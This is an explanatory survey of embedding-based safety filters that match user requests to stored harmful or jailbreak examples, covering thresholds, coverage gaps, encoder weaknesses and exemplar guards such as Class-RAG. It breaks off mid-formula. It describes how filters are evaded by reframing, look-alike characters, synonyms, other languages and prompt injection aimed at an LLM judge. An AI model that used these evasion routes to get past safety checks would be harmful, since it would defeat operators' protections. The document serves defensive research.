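# Coverage gaps in safety filters that match requests against known harmful examples

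## How a filter built on known harmful requests decides

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to refuse harmful requests. That training fails often enough that operators also put filters, or guardrails, around the model. A guardrail is a separate program that checks the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and either passes the text or replaces it with a refusal. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, sorts them by method: some apply fixed rules, some run a trained classifier, and some send the text to a second language model.

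Many safety filters compare each new request with a collection of harmful requests that users have sent or testers have written, and block it if it closely resembles one of them. This method is fast, and operators can easily keep the collection up to date, but it misses harmful requests that resemble nothing in the collection. How many it misses depends on what the collection contains and how the filter measures resemblance.

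### From a request to a verdict

The example store is the filter's collection of known harmful requests. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends filling it from public repositories, research datasets and red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

An encoder then turns each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers made so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. Encoders can be small. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses one with about 33 million parameters, while a typical chatbot has billions. It computes a list for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the lists, so every text gets 384 numbers, whatever its length. The operator encodes the stored texts once and keeps the results, so each new request requires only one more encoding.

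To compare two embeddings, the filter treats each as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The lengths of the arrows don't affect it.

The decision needs one more number, the similarity threshold $t$. Write $f$ for the encoder and $S$ for the store. A similarity filter flags request $x$ if

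$$\max_{e \in S} \cos\big(f(x), f(e)\big) \ge t.$$

The filter's decision depends only on the stored example closest to the request. A request very close to one example fails the check even if it is far from ten thousand others, while a request moderately close to all of them passes.

Working tools follow this rule with small differences. According to *Vector DB integration*, a manual page for the open-source library resk-llm-ts, the library's filter blocks a request when the maximum similarity exceeds the threshold. The page suggests starting with a threshold between 0.85 and 0.9. Two other open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions an application has given its model. Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested both in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*. Vigil computes a distance, roughly one minus the cosine, and raises an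 alarm if any stored example is nearer than the threshold. Rebuff uses the highest similarity among the 20 nearest examples, which is equivalent.

A threshold is meaningful only for a specific encoder, so a product set to 0.85 is not necessarily stricter than one set to 0.47. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, uses 0.47 in its example and explains that the figure holds for one encoder and a small set of test requests. If an operator changes the encoder but keeps the threshold, the filter behaves differently without producing an error message.

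### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers per text. The store holds one harmful request, at (1, 0), and the cosine similarity threshold is 0.85. A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of just under 32 degrees, so the filter blocks any text whose vector is within about 32 degrees of the stored request on either side.

| Request | Angle from the stored one | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Verdict |
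|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase of the harmful request | 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.94 | blocked |
| Harmless question on the same subject | 25°, on the other side | (0.91, −0.42) | 0.91 | blocked, wrongly |
| Same harmful aim in a different framing | 50° | (0.64, 0.77) | 0.64 | passed, wrongly |

The filter compares requests by angle alone, without measuring harm. The harmless question shares more vocabulary and subject matter with the stored request than the reframed one does, so no threshold can catch the reframed request without also blocking the harmless question. A threshold of 0.92 would allow the harmless question and still catch the paraphrase, but it would miss the reframed request, which is caught only at 0.64 or less.

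If the reframed request is added to the store, the filter catches it, along with every other request from 18 to 82 degrees. It also now blocks any harmless requests in that range that used to pass.

### Votes, averages and lists of permitted requests

Some filters store harmless examples as well and let the neighbours vote. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, describes one called kNNGuard, which keeps 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples per task. For each new request it finds the 13 nearest and computes

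$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one. A rejected example at distance 0.1 weighs as much as two allowed ones at 0.2, and those three alone would give a score of 0.5. (kNNGuard takes the same kind of vote on a language model's internal activations, and leans towards whichever of the two scores is further from the midpoint.)

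The vote can correct the error on the wrongly blocked question in the table, because a few allowed examples stored near it would outvote the harmful one. The vote's score stays the same if every distance is multiplied by five, so it still classifies a request unlike any stored example, using whichever examples are nearest. The threshold rule lets such a request through.

A filter can also average across stored examples. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) scores a request by its three most similar stored jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares each request with a single point, the average embedding of all known unsafe prompts, and uses the score to determine how strict an instruction the model receives. A single comparison takes little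 compute, but the average can lie far from every example that went into it. For instance, the average of two stored requests 100 degrees apart is 50 degrees from each, so a filter with a threshold of 0.85 would miss both.

An operator can also list what to permit. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, the documentation for a commercial gateway between applications and models, describes a deny list and an allow list, both matched by embedding. The filter always blocks a request that matches the deny list. If there is an allow list, it also blocks any request that matches nothing on that list, whereas a filter with only a deny list lets unfamiliar requests through. An allow list suits an assistant with a narrow job, but the operator of a general chatbot could hardly list everything users may ask.

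### Four uses of the same examples

Direct matching is one of four ways to build a filter from labelled requests. They differ in whether the examples must be available when a request arrives.

In direct matching they do. Delete an example, and requests that only it matched will pass from then on.

Once trained, a classifier built on embeddings can work without its training examples. Ahmed and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless requests. The simplest, logistic regression, learns one weight for each of the 384 numbers in an embedding, plus a constant, and converts the weighted sum into a probability of harm. The trained filter keeps only these 385 learned numbers. They define a flat boundary through the embedding space, so the filter can block a request that is far from every training example if it falls on the harmful side.

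One of the seven was a vote among the five nearest examples, which keeps its examples, as direct matching does. The vote reached 86.0% recall (the share of harmful requests caught) and 96.3% precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful). The best trained classifier, built from many small decision trees, reached 95.9% and 95.2% on the same embeddings. Learning a boundary therefore raised recall by about ten points and lowered precision by about one, at a single decision threshold and on requests that resembled the training data. At its normal setting, the same classifier caught none of 60 requests from an attack method missing from its training data, so it still had the gaps in its examples.

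An exemplar guard, such as Class-RAG, is a language model that takes a new request and the nearest stored cases as input and classifies the request. The result depends on what is in the store at that time and on the model's weights, because the model has to determine whether the cases apply.

The fourth use is to fine-tune a guard model, which means training a language model further on the examples until it can classify requests without consulting them. Meta's Llama Guard models are of this type. They store what they learned in their weights, so, as Ronchetti points out, a change of policy requires collecting new data and training again.

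Designers also use these methods in sequence. *GuardrailAgent* first flags requests that closely match known jailbreaks, then checks the rest against written summaries of attack strategies.

### Why operators use them

One advantage of these filters is their speed. Ahmed and colleagues encoded a request in about 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor. Their nearest-neighbour version took roughly 70 to 90 milliseconds in total, compared with the 255 milliseconds they reported for Llama Guard 2.

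Updating the filter also takes little work. Vigil's own guide, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, gives a single call that embeds new texts and adds them to the store. This requires no retraining, so an operator who has the text of a new attack can plausibly block its near copies within minutes. Managed services are slower. Microsoft's *Custom categories* describes a "rapid" option, which pairs embedding search with a light classifier, and a "standard" option, which trains a model and can take several hours. Han (2024), in *Announcing Custom Categories Public Preview in Azure AI Content Safety*, estimated that the rapid option takes about an hour for text.

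The third reason is that an operator can trace each verdict to a stored example. Vigil's sample output lists five stored texts that match a request to disregard earlier instructions, with distances from almost zero for the identical wording to 0.07 for a version with one or two words changed. Kong can return the matched deny prompt and its distance in the error message. An analyst who finds a harmless request blocked can look up the example responsible and remove or reword it, which nobody can do with a weight in a fine-tuned model.

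The same detail would help an attacker work out what the store covers. Kong therefore advises against showing this detail to clients outside the organisation. In API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, only users with permission to edit the filter can use the test tool, which displays the highest-scoring example.

Antivirus software used this design decades earlier and had the same weakness. A signature scanner flags any file that contains a byte pattern from a known malicious file. It misses a new virus, or an old one altered enough, until an analyst adds its signature. Vigil includes a similar scanner that uses text patterns written for YARA, a tool for malware analysts. Gakh and Bahsi found that this scanner missed requests that replaced the expected verb with a synonym absent from the patterns. Vigil's embedding comparison caught every request in the plain form of that attack.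 Embedding comparison can match a request that is similar to a stored example but worded differently, though someone still has to have stored that example.

### Coverage, and the requests it refers to

Coverage is the share of harmful requests, under a stated distribution, that the store allows the filter to catch. For direct matching the definition is exact. If $D$ is the distribution from which harmful requests come, then

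$$\text{coverage}_D(S,t) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{e \in S} \cos\big(f(x), f(e)\big) \ge t\Big].$$

Recall on a test set estimates coverage for the distribution that the test set represents. With an exemplar guard, recall may be lower than coverage because the model can misjudge a request even when the store supplies the right example. A coverage gap is a region of harmful requests that the filter misses because nothing in the store is close enough. Kong documents one in its own product, where a request in another language can score below the threshold and get past a deny prompt with the same meaning.

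In practice, coverage depends a good deal on $D$. Gakh and Bahsi built eleven classes of attack, with 1,000 requests in each, aimed at extracting an application's hidden instructions. With one store, one encoder and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, Vigil's comparison caught 100% of the class that the store represented best, 85.9% of plainly worded requests, and 55.9% of requests in which look-alike characters replaced letters. The filter's coverage would be about 85% on an equal mix of the eleven classes, but 56% if every attacker substituted characters.

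They also added character-substituted examples to Rebuff's store without changing the threshold. Recall on character-substituted requests rose from 71.8% to 99.7%, while recall on plain requests rose only from 91.4% to 92.7%. The added examples used the same technique as the test requests, so the increase is weak evidence that the filter would catch disguises missing from its store.

Coverage is often reported with precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks. Unlike precision, the false positive rate does not depend on how common attacks are. In Gakh and Bahsi's comparison, a trained classifier called LLM Guard flagged 12.7% of harmless requests but still had 98.9% precision, because the test set contained eleven attacks for every harmless request. If one request in a hundred were harmful,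 the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer despite the defence. As Wang and colleagues define it, an attempt succeeds only if it gets past both the filter and the model's own refusals, so the rate can be low when the model refuses well, even if the filter has large gaps. They therefore also measure the share of attempts that get past the filter, whether or not the model then refuses. For attacks drawn from $D$, this share is one minus recall, and it is the figure to compare with coverage.

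A coverage figure is close to meaningless without naming the distribution of requests it was measured on. Last month's logs and a public benchmark, for example, are different distributions. Coverage is lowest on requests from an attacker who can keep trying, because the filter blocks attempts that match its stored examples and the attacker moves on to wordings that don't match.

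## What embeddings treat as similar, and what a lower threshold costs

Whether a request lands near a stored example depends on how developers trained the encoder. They usually train encoders for search, using pairs of related texts that aren't labeled for harm.

### How training decides which texts are close

Developers build many recent encoders by further training ordinary language models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, describes a run with about 1.2 million such pairs. Each training step embeds 48 pairs, so a text has one right partner and 47 wrong ones from the other pairs. The step adjusts the encoder's weights to raise the text's cosine similarity with the right partner and lower it with the wrong ones.

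This method is called contrastive learning. Its usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of the two texts in pair $i$, $B$ is the number of pairs in the step, and $\tau$ is a small constant called the temperature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\tau$ is 0.05 and that a text has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner and 0.3 with each of the 47 others in the batch. The fraction is then 0.998 and the loss about 0.002, so the training step barely changes the encoder. In a random batch the 47 others are mostly about other subjects, so an encoder that distinguishes texts only by subject can reach a loss this low. If one of the 47 is replaced by a text on the same subject, with a cosine of 0.78, the fraction drops to 0.60, the loss rises to 0.51,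 and training starts to push that text away from the original.

Developers deliberately add hard negatives to the training data, which are texts that resemble a query but should not match it. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters on 1,024,000 examples, with hard negatives that another model had selected. In search data, a hard negative is typically a passage on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. Such data will rarely pair a harmful request with a similar harmless one unless someone adds the pair on purpose.

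Wording gets in the same way. Many of the Neurograf pairs share much of their vocabulary, so matching words also lowers the loss.

The tests that developers use to compare encoders favour topic too. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes one common test in which people rate sentence pairs on a scale where 0 means different topics, 0.2 means the same topic without equivalent meaning, and 1 means full equivalence. The scale doesn't measure what the writer wants to do with the answer.

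An ordinary encoder tends to group requests by wording and subject rather than purpose, unless its developers trained it on pairs chosen for shared purpose. If one person asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas together in order to keep them apart, and another asks in order to hurt a housemate, the encoder will tend to place the requests close together because they may share nearly every word. It will tend to place two fraud requests further apart, such as one for a text message that pretends to be from a bank and one for a phone script in which the caller poses as a grandson in trouble. Both aim to take money by deceit, but they have different subjects and few words in common.

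### Telling the encoder to represent something else

Some encoders accept an instruction along with the text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), for instance, puts a short label in front of each query, with different labels for web search, question answering, fact checking and code, so the same text can get a different embedding for each task. If an instruction could make embeddings reflect a request's method rather than its topic, an operator would have an easy way to match attacks that use an old trick on a new subject.

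*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested this on prompt injections. It collected 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks and replaced the attacker's demand in each with a placeholder, leaving mostly the text around the demand. A language model labelled every template with the techniques it used, following the paper's taxonomy of how attacks are constructed.

F2LLM-v2-14B, an open encoder with 14 billion parameters, then embedded each template twice, once without an instruction and once with the instruction "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." The k-means clustering algorithm sorted each set of embeddings into 33 groups, the same number as the labeled techniques, without access to the labels. A second encoder embedded the templates without an instruction, and k-means grouped those embeddings in the same way. The study then measured how well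 the groups agreed with the taxonomy.

| Encoder | Normalised mutual information | Adjusted Rand index | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM with the instruction | 0.609 | 0.387 | 0.514 |
| F2LLM without it | 0.490 | 0.137 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B without it | 0.410 | 0.055 | 0.261 |

All three scores equal 1 for a perfect match. The taxonomy labels formed 631 combinations with about seven templates each, and such small categories inflate the score in the first column. The other two scores subtract the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level. Damianakis and Psounis consider adjusted mutual information the most informative of the three, and the instructed encoder's score on that measure is about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

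The instruction helped, but one benchmark accounts for much of the gain. That benchmark supplied 2,000 of the templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. With all templates, adjusted mutual information averaged 0.51 with the instruction and 0.34 without it over five runs. When Damianakis and Psounis scored only the other 2,663 templates, the averages were 0.37 and 0.33. Grouping those templates only by source benchmark gave 0.32.

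With the instructed encoder, two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 47.8% of the time if they used the same set of techniques, and 9.3% of the time if they used different sets. Templates from different benchmarks that used the same set shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, less often than two templates picked at random from the whole collection (4.8%). Even with the instruction, the clusters mostly reflected each benchmark's phrasing. An operator who fills a store from one collection should therefore not count on an instruction to make the store match the same techniques when another collection words them differently.

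The experiment tested only attack templates, so the scores don't show how many harmless requests would have embeddings close to those of attacks. A live request also contains the attacker's actual demand, which brings back some of the topic that the placeholders removed.

### Where attack prompts sit inside a chat model

Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, compared a chat model's own internal representations of 60 harmless prompts, 60 plainly harmful ones, and 60 jailbreak prompts from four automated attack methods. These representations are the lists of numbers that each of the model's successive layers produces for every token.

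In an early layer, such as the sixth, the jailbreak prompts lay close to the harmful ones. In the final layer a straight line could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, but the jailbreak prompts lay between the two groups. In Llama 2 and Vicuna, which each have 32 layers, small classifiers trained on individual layers up to about the twelfth recognised more than 80% of the jailbreak prompts that the models had failed to refuse. Classifiers trained on later layers did much worse.

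Zhao and colleagues built a defence on this. For each early layer, they stored two averages, one over harmful prompts the model had refused and one over harmless prompts. A new prompt scores one point for each layer where it is closer to the harmful average, and the model refuses if the total passes a limit. The defence cut attack success by roughly 85%, compared with about 50% for the best earlier defences.

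The models date from 2023 and the layer analysis used 180 prompts, so the exact layer numbers may not hold for current models. The finding matters most for filters that compare a chat model's internal activations, as kNNGuard does in part, because their coverage could depend heavily on which layer they read. It is less relevant to filters that use a separate encoder, since contrastive training reshapes the encoder's final layer. For a filter that reads a chat model's final layer, a threshold low enough to catch the attack prompts, which lie between the harmful and harmless ones, would also come closer to flagging harmless prompts.

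### Sentences and their opposites

Negation is a good test of what an encoder overlooks, because one short word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, added a negated version of one sentence in each pair, and ran them through eight encoders that had scored well on a public leaderboard.

When people had rated a pair as dissimilar, the sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99.27% of cases. That may be reasonable, since the negation keeps the topic. But the negation was also closer in 51.57% of cases for pairs that people had rated roughly similar, between 0.6 and 0.8. Near-equivalent pairs were the only group in which the paraphrase was usually closer, in 77.25% of cases.

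Longer texts can dilute the change further. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences produced a cosine of 0.98, higher than for the harmless change of emphasis.

Newer encoders still have the problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents so that each contradicted one claim in the original and kept the rest, which gave about 63,000 pairs. They then checked which version scored higher for a query on the topic. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter encoder ranked the original higher in 58.1% of pairs and a Jina encoder in 56.3%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The encoders' scores for the two versions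 typically differed by 0.01 or less, so reversing a claim hardly changed them. BM25, a decades-old keyword-matching formula, ranked the original higher in 83.9% of pairs. These percentages aren't error rates, because both versions were on the topic.

In a filter that stores only harmful examples, this weakness mainly hurts harmless users. The filter may block someone who asks how to stop a relative from doing something dangerous, because the question's embedding is close to that of a stored request to do it. The harmful request still matches the stored example. Filters that also store allowed examples can let harmful requests through, because a harmful request may be close to an allowed one that differs by a "not", and the vote may then favor allowing it.

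An embedding may still encode negation even when cosine similarity does not reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in encoders that match images with captions, adding "not" moved a caption's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) compared such encoders with a text-only encoder, which did separate plain captions from negated ones along a distinct axis.

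A classifier trained on embeddings can give extra weight to a direction like that, which cosine similarity cannot do. This may be one reason why the best trained classifier of Ahmed and colleagues caught more harmful requests than a neighbour vote on the same embeddings. Cao's remedy is similar. It uses sets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation to calculate how much each number in the embedding helps rank the paraphrase above the negation, then gives the helpful numbers more weight without changing the encoder. An operator could try the same method with harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, though Cao tested it only on negation.

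*Reproducing NevIR* (2025), which repeated an earlier test of how search systems handle negation, found that fine-tuning on negated examples improved results on that test but could make ordinary search worse. Language models that read the query and the candidate documents together did best on the negation test.

### Whether one embedding per text is enough

Another line of work asks what any encoder could achieve if it must squeeze each text into a single embedding. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of $n$ documents and require that every possible group of $k$ documents be the top result for some query. Each document in the group must beat all the others by a score gap of at least $2\gamma$. They prove that the embeddings then need at least

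$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

dimensions.

The proof compares volumes. Two queries with different correct groups must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query points don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$, which has room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them. Each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ groups requires its own ball, so $\binom{n}{k} \le (1+1/\gamma)^d$.

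With a million documents and a $\gamma$ of 0.1, the bound is 425 dimensions for groups of 100 and 3,296 for groups of 1,000. The largest encoders in research use about 4,096 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, with very simple questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two correct answers among 50,000 short descriptions of people. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best encoder put fewer than 60% in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all 46 descriptions and 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly.

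A similarity filter's task is much easier than the one the theorem assumes, because the filter can catch a harmful request if just one stored example scores above the threshold. With $k=1$ and a million stored examples, the formula gives a minimum of 6 dimensions, and the small encoder in Reflex-Guard has 384. Even kNNGuard's vote, which uses 13 neighbours out of 100, would need only 16 dimensions to allow every possible set of neighbours. Real encoders need more than these minimums, but the theorem gives no reason to blame a filter's coverage gaps on the length of its embeddings.

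Later results support this reading. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, use almost the same rule as a similarity filter. Relevant documents must score above a threshold by some margin, and irrelevant ones below it by the same margin. They prove that embeddings with nearly the best possible margin exist in a dimension that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. The theorem does not show that training on real text will find these embeddings.

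Encoders often fail to place a query near the documents it should retrieve. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) fixed the document embeddings of 20 search datasets and calculated an embedding for each query that would retrieve the right documents. On nearly all of the datasets, these embeddings could reach at least 95% recall. Actual encoders rarely passed 50% and were often below 25%.

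Fine-tuning mostly improved the encoders on the queries they were trained on. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching a question to a document takes some reasoning, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder averaged 98.2% recall on its training queries and 24.5% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues also prove that for one artificial task, a small network could encode every query perfectly, but a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Nobody has shown that recognising harmful requests is a task of that kind. The gap between training and new queries matters more in practice, because an operator who fine-tunes an encoder on logged attacks could see excellent results on those attacks and poor results on new ones.

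An encoder can also keep a separate embedding for each token instead of one for the whole text. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed ranking tasks for which single embeddings must be exponentially large but a moderate set of embeddings per text is enough. In Wikum and colleagues' experiments on LIMIT, a fine-tuned encoder of this type reached 99.8% recall on new queries, compared with 6.8% for a fine-tuned single-embedding encoder. A filter using this type of encoder would need more storage and make slower comparisons, and these tests didn't include harmful requests.

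### Lowering the threshold

An operator who can't change the encoder can still change the threshold. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.64 catches the reframed request. It also widens the blocked range around the stored example from about 64 degrees to 100, and any harmless request in the added 36 degrees becomes a false alarm. The blocked range around every other stored example widens in the same way.

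Thresholds don't carry over between encoders, partly because some encoders place texts closer together than others. For pairs that people had rated as dissimilar, most of the encoders Cao tested gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave 0.6 to 1. Adding examples to the store also gives harmless requests more chances to match. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier work in which search with single embeddings returned more false positives as the collection grew.

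Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The filter flags 80 of the harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 80 out of 5,080, or about 1.6%.

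In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half of the flagged requests to be harmful at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%.

The next table adds a stricter and a looser threshold. The rates are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which each further gain in recall brings a larger increase in false positives than the last.

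| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.05% | 60 | 500 | 10.7% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.5% | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Loose | 90% | 2% | 90 | 20,000 | 0.4% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 225 false alarms for each additional harmful request caught, and moving from middle to loose adds 1,500. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, so an operator might accept it for requests about mass-casualty weapons but not for requests to write insults.

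### How vector-database detectors did in 2025

Gakh and Bahsi measured this trade-off on the embedding comparisons in Vigil and Rebuff, which keep their stored examples in a vector database. They loaded both tools with the same two public sets of known attacks, then tested them on their 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests. Both tools raised many false alarms at their default thresholds. Gakh and Bahsi then looked for better thresholds, using a score that weighted precision far more heavily than recall.

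| Detector | Threshold chosen | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil | distance below 0.173 (similarity above about 0.827) | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Rebuff | similarity above 0.828 | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Rebuff with character-substituted attacks added to the store | similarity above 0.835 | 93.0% | 0.6% |

All three detectors had a precision of 99.9% on this test set, in which attacks far outnumbered harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the best detector would flag 93 harmful requests and about 6,000 harmless ones per million, for a precision of 1.5%. These figures are almost the same as those in the invented example above.

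Results could be worse on real traffic. The final scores come from the same requests used to choose the thresholds, which tends to make results look better than they are. The false positive rate of 0.6% is six requests out of 1,000, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.3%. The harmless requests were also typical for an assistant that answers questions about documents. A service whose users discuss computer security would probably get more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

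The results were sensitive to small changes in the threshold. For Rebuff with the enlarged store, recall by type of attack averaged 97% at the lower threshold of 0.828. Raising the threshold by 0.007 therefore let through more than 400 additional attacks out of 11,000.

### Reviewing matches instead of blocking them

Instead of blocking flagged requests, the filter can pass them to a slower, more accurate check, so that a false alarm causes a short delay rather than a refusal. At Llama Guard 2's 255 milliseconds per request, checking a million requests one after another takes about 71 hours, while checking only the 5,080 flagged ones takes about 22 minutes. Human review is less practical because 5,080 requests would take about 85 hours at one minute each.

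If the second check confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 98% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 76 harmful and 100 harmless requests out of the 5,080 flagged, and precision rises from 1.6% to 43%. At the loose threshold in the earlier table, it would block about 86 harmful and 400 harmless requests. The second check thus makes a lower threshold practical, although lowering the threshold still blocks more harmless requests. The assumed 98% may be too high, since the harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones that most resemble attacks.

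Reviewing flagged requests can remove false alarms, but it can't catch harmful requests that stayed below the threshold, so the system's recall can't exceed the filter's. Gakh and Bahsi measured a similar effect in Vigil, which ignores a match in its vector database unless a trained classifier also flags the request, and ignores the classifier unless there is a match. Vigil's other checks can still raise an alarm alone. By itself, the classifier caught 98.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5.0% of harmless requests. Under the full policy, false alarms fell to zero in 1,000 requests, but recall fell to 83.8%. Gakh and Bahsi objected that this arrangement wastes the classifier's ability to recognise attacks unlike any in the database.

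They also tried raising an alarm whenever a request matched the database or was flagged by both the classifier and a language model judge. Together with two simpler checks, this caught 98.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests. But it runs the compute-heavy checks on all traffic, so it loses the savings that made review attractive.

A language model used as a reviewer can itself be manipulated, because it has to read the attacker's text. Rebuff's judge scored attacks as harmless when an added passage led it to assess a different, innocent text. Some manipulations that had worked on the older GPT-3.5 failed against GPT-4o, but this one did not. Gakh and Bahsi traced the fault to the way Rebuff inserted the user's text into the judge's instructions, and concluded that a stronger model would not fix it.

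## Guards that show a model the nearest stored cases

A language model that reviews flagged requests usually receives only the request. In an exemplar guard, it also receives the nearest stored cases and their labels. In principle, it can then dismiss a close match that doesn't apply and recognise harm even when no stored case is close.

Let $c$ be the store's coverage, taken here as the share of harmful requests that have a relevant stored case nearby. Let $r_1$ be the guard's recall on those requests and $r_0$ its recall on the rest. Then

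$$\text{recall} = c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_0.$$

A similarity filter has $r_1 = 1$ and $r_0 = 0$, so its recall equals its coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exemplar guard has an $r_1$ of 0.95 and an $r_0$ of 0.5. At 70% coverage, its recall would be 81.5%, and at 40% coverage, it would still be 68%. For a given $r_1$, a higher $r_0$ means that gaps in the store reduce the guard's recall less.

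### How Class-RAG reads its neighbours

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exemplar guard built at Meta. The name comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and adds them to a language model's input. The researchers tested the guard on prompts for image generators.

The guard stores its examples in a safe library and an unsafe library. Each entry has a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label written by a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. When a request arrives, an encoder called DRAGON embeds it, and a search finds the two nearest entries in each library, using straight-line distance instead of cosine. The system puts these four entries above the request in a fixed template. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reads the whole text, and the guard's score is the probability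 this model gives to "unsafe" as the next word.

The search always returns two cases of each label, so counting labels would always give a tie. The model has to work out which cases resemble the request and whether their labels apply to it. It gets four cases even when nothing in either library is relevant.

The classifier was trained on 61,128 prompts from the CoPro dataset, each with its four neighbours. For every prompt, the larger Llama model wrote a short rationale that cited one or more of the neighbours, and the classifier learned to output its verdict first, then the citation, then the rationale. In use, it stops after the verdict, which saves time.

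One training prompt describes a surgeon guiding a scalpel through tissue. Its four neighbours all describe surgery in nearly the same words, but two are marked safe and two unsafe. The prompt is labelled "unsafe" in CoPro, and the rationale cites the first unsafe neighbour. Because the prompt barely differs from the two safe neighbours, an example like this probably teaches the model to copy the label of whichever neighbour has the closest wording.

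Chen and colleagues stored only about 12% of the training prompts. CoPro assigns each prompt to a concept. For every concept, they used k-means clustering to sort the safe prompts into seven groups, then stored the prompt at the centre of each group. They did the same with the unsafe prompts, which brought the total to 7,050 entries, 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe. This method spreads the entries across all the concepts and avoids storing near-duplicates.

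This way of building a library also favours typical prompts. For a second library, drawn from other datasets, the researchers grouped safe prompts into 1,000 clusters and unsafe prompts into another 1,000, then discarded any cluster that held only one prompt. That left 991 safe entries and 700 unsafe ones, so the library lost about 300 unsafe prompts that were unlike the others. A live request resembling one of those prompts could have no close case in the library.

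### New cases, same model

The main experiment changed the library but not the model's weights. It used two outside datasets, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion (UD). I2P++ mixes prompts for unsafe images with captions from COCO, a collection of photographs, and treats all the captions as safe. UD is much smaller and closer to CoPro.

Chen and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. To compute it, rank the test requests from the highest score to the lowest and flag the top $n$. If $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall at that point, then

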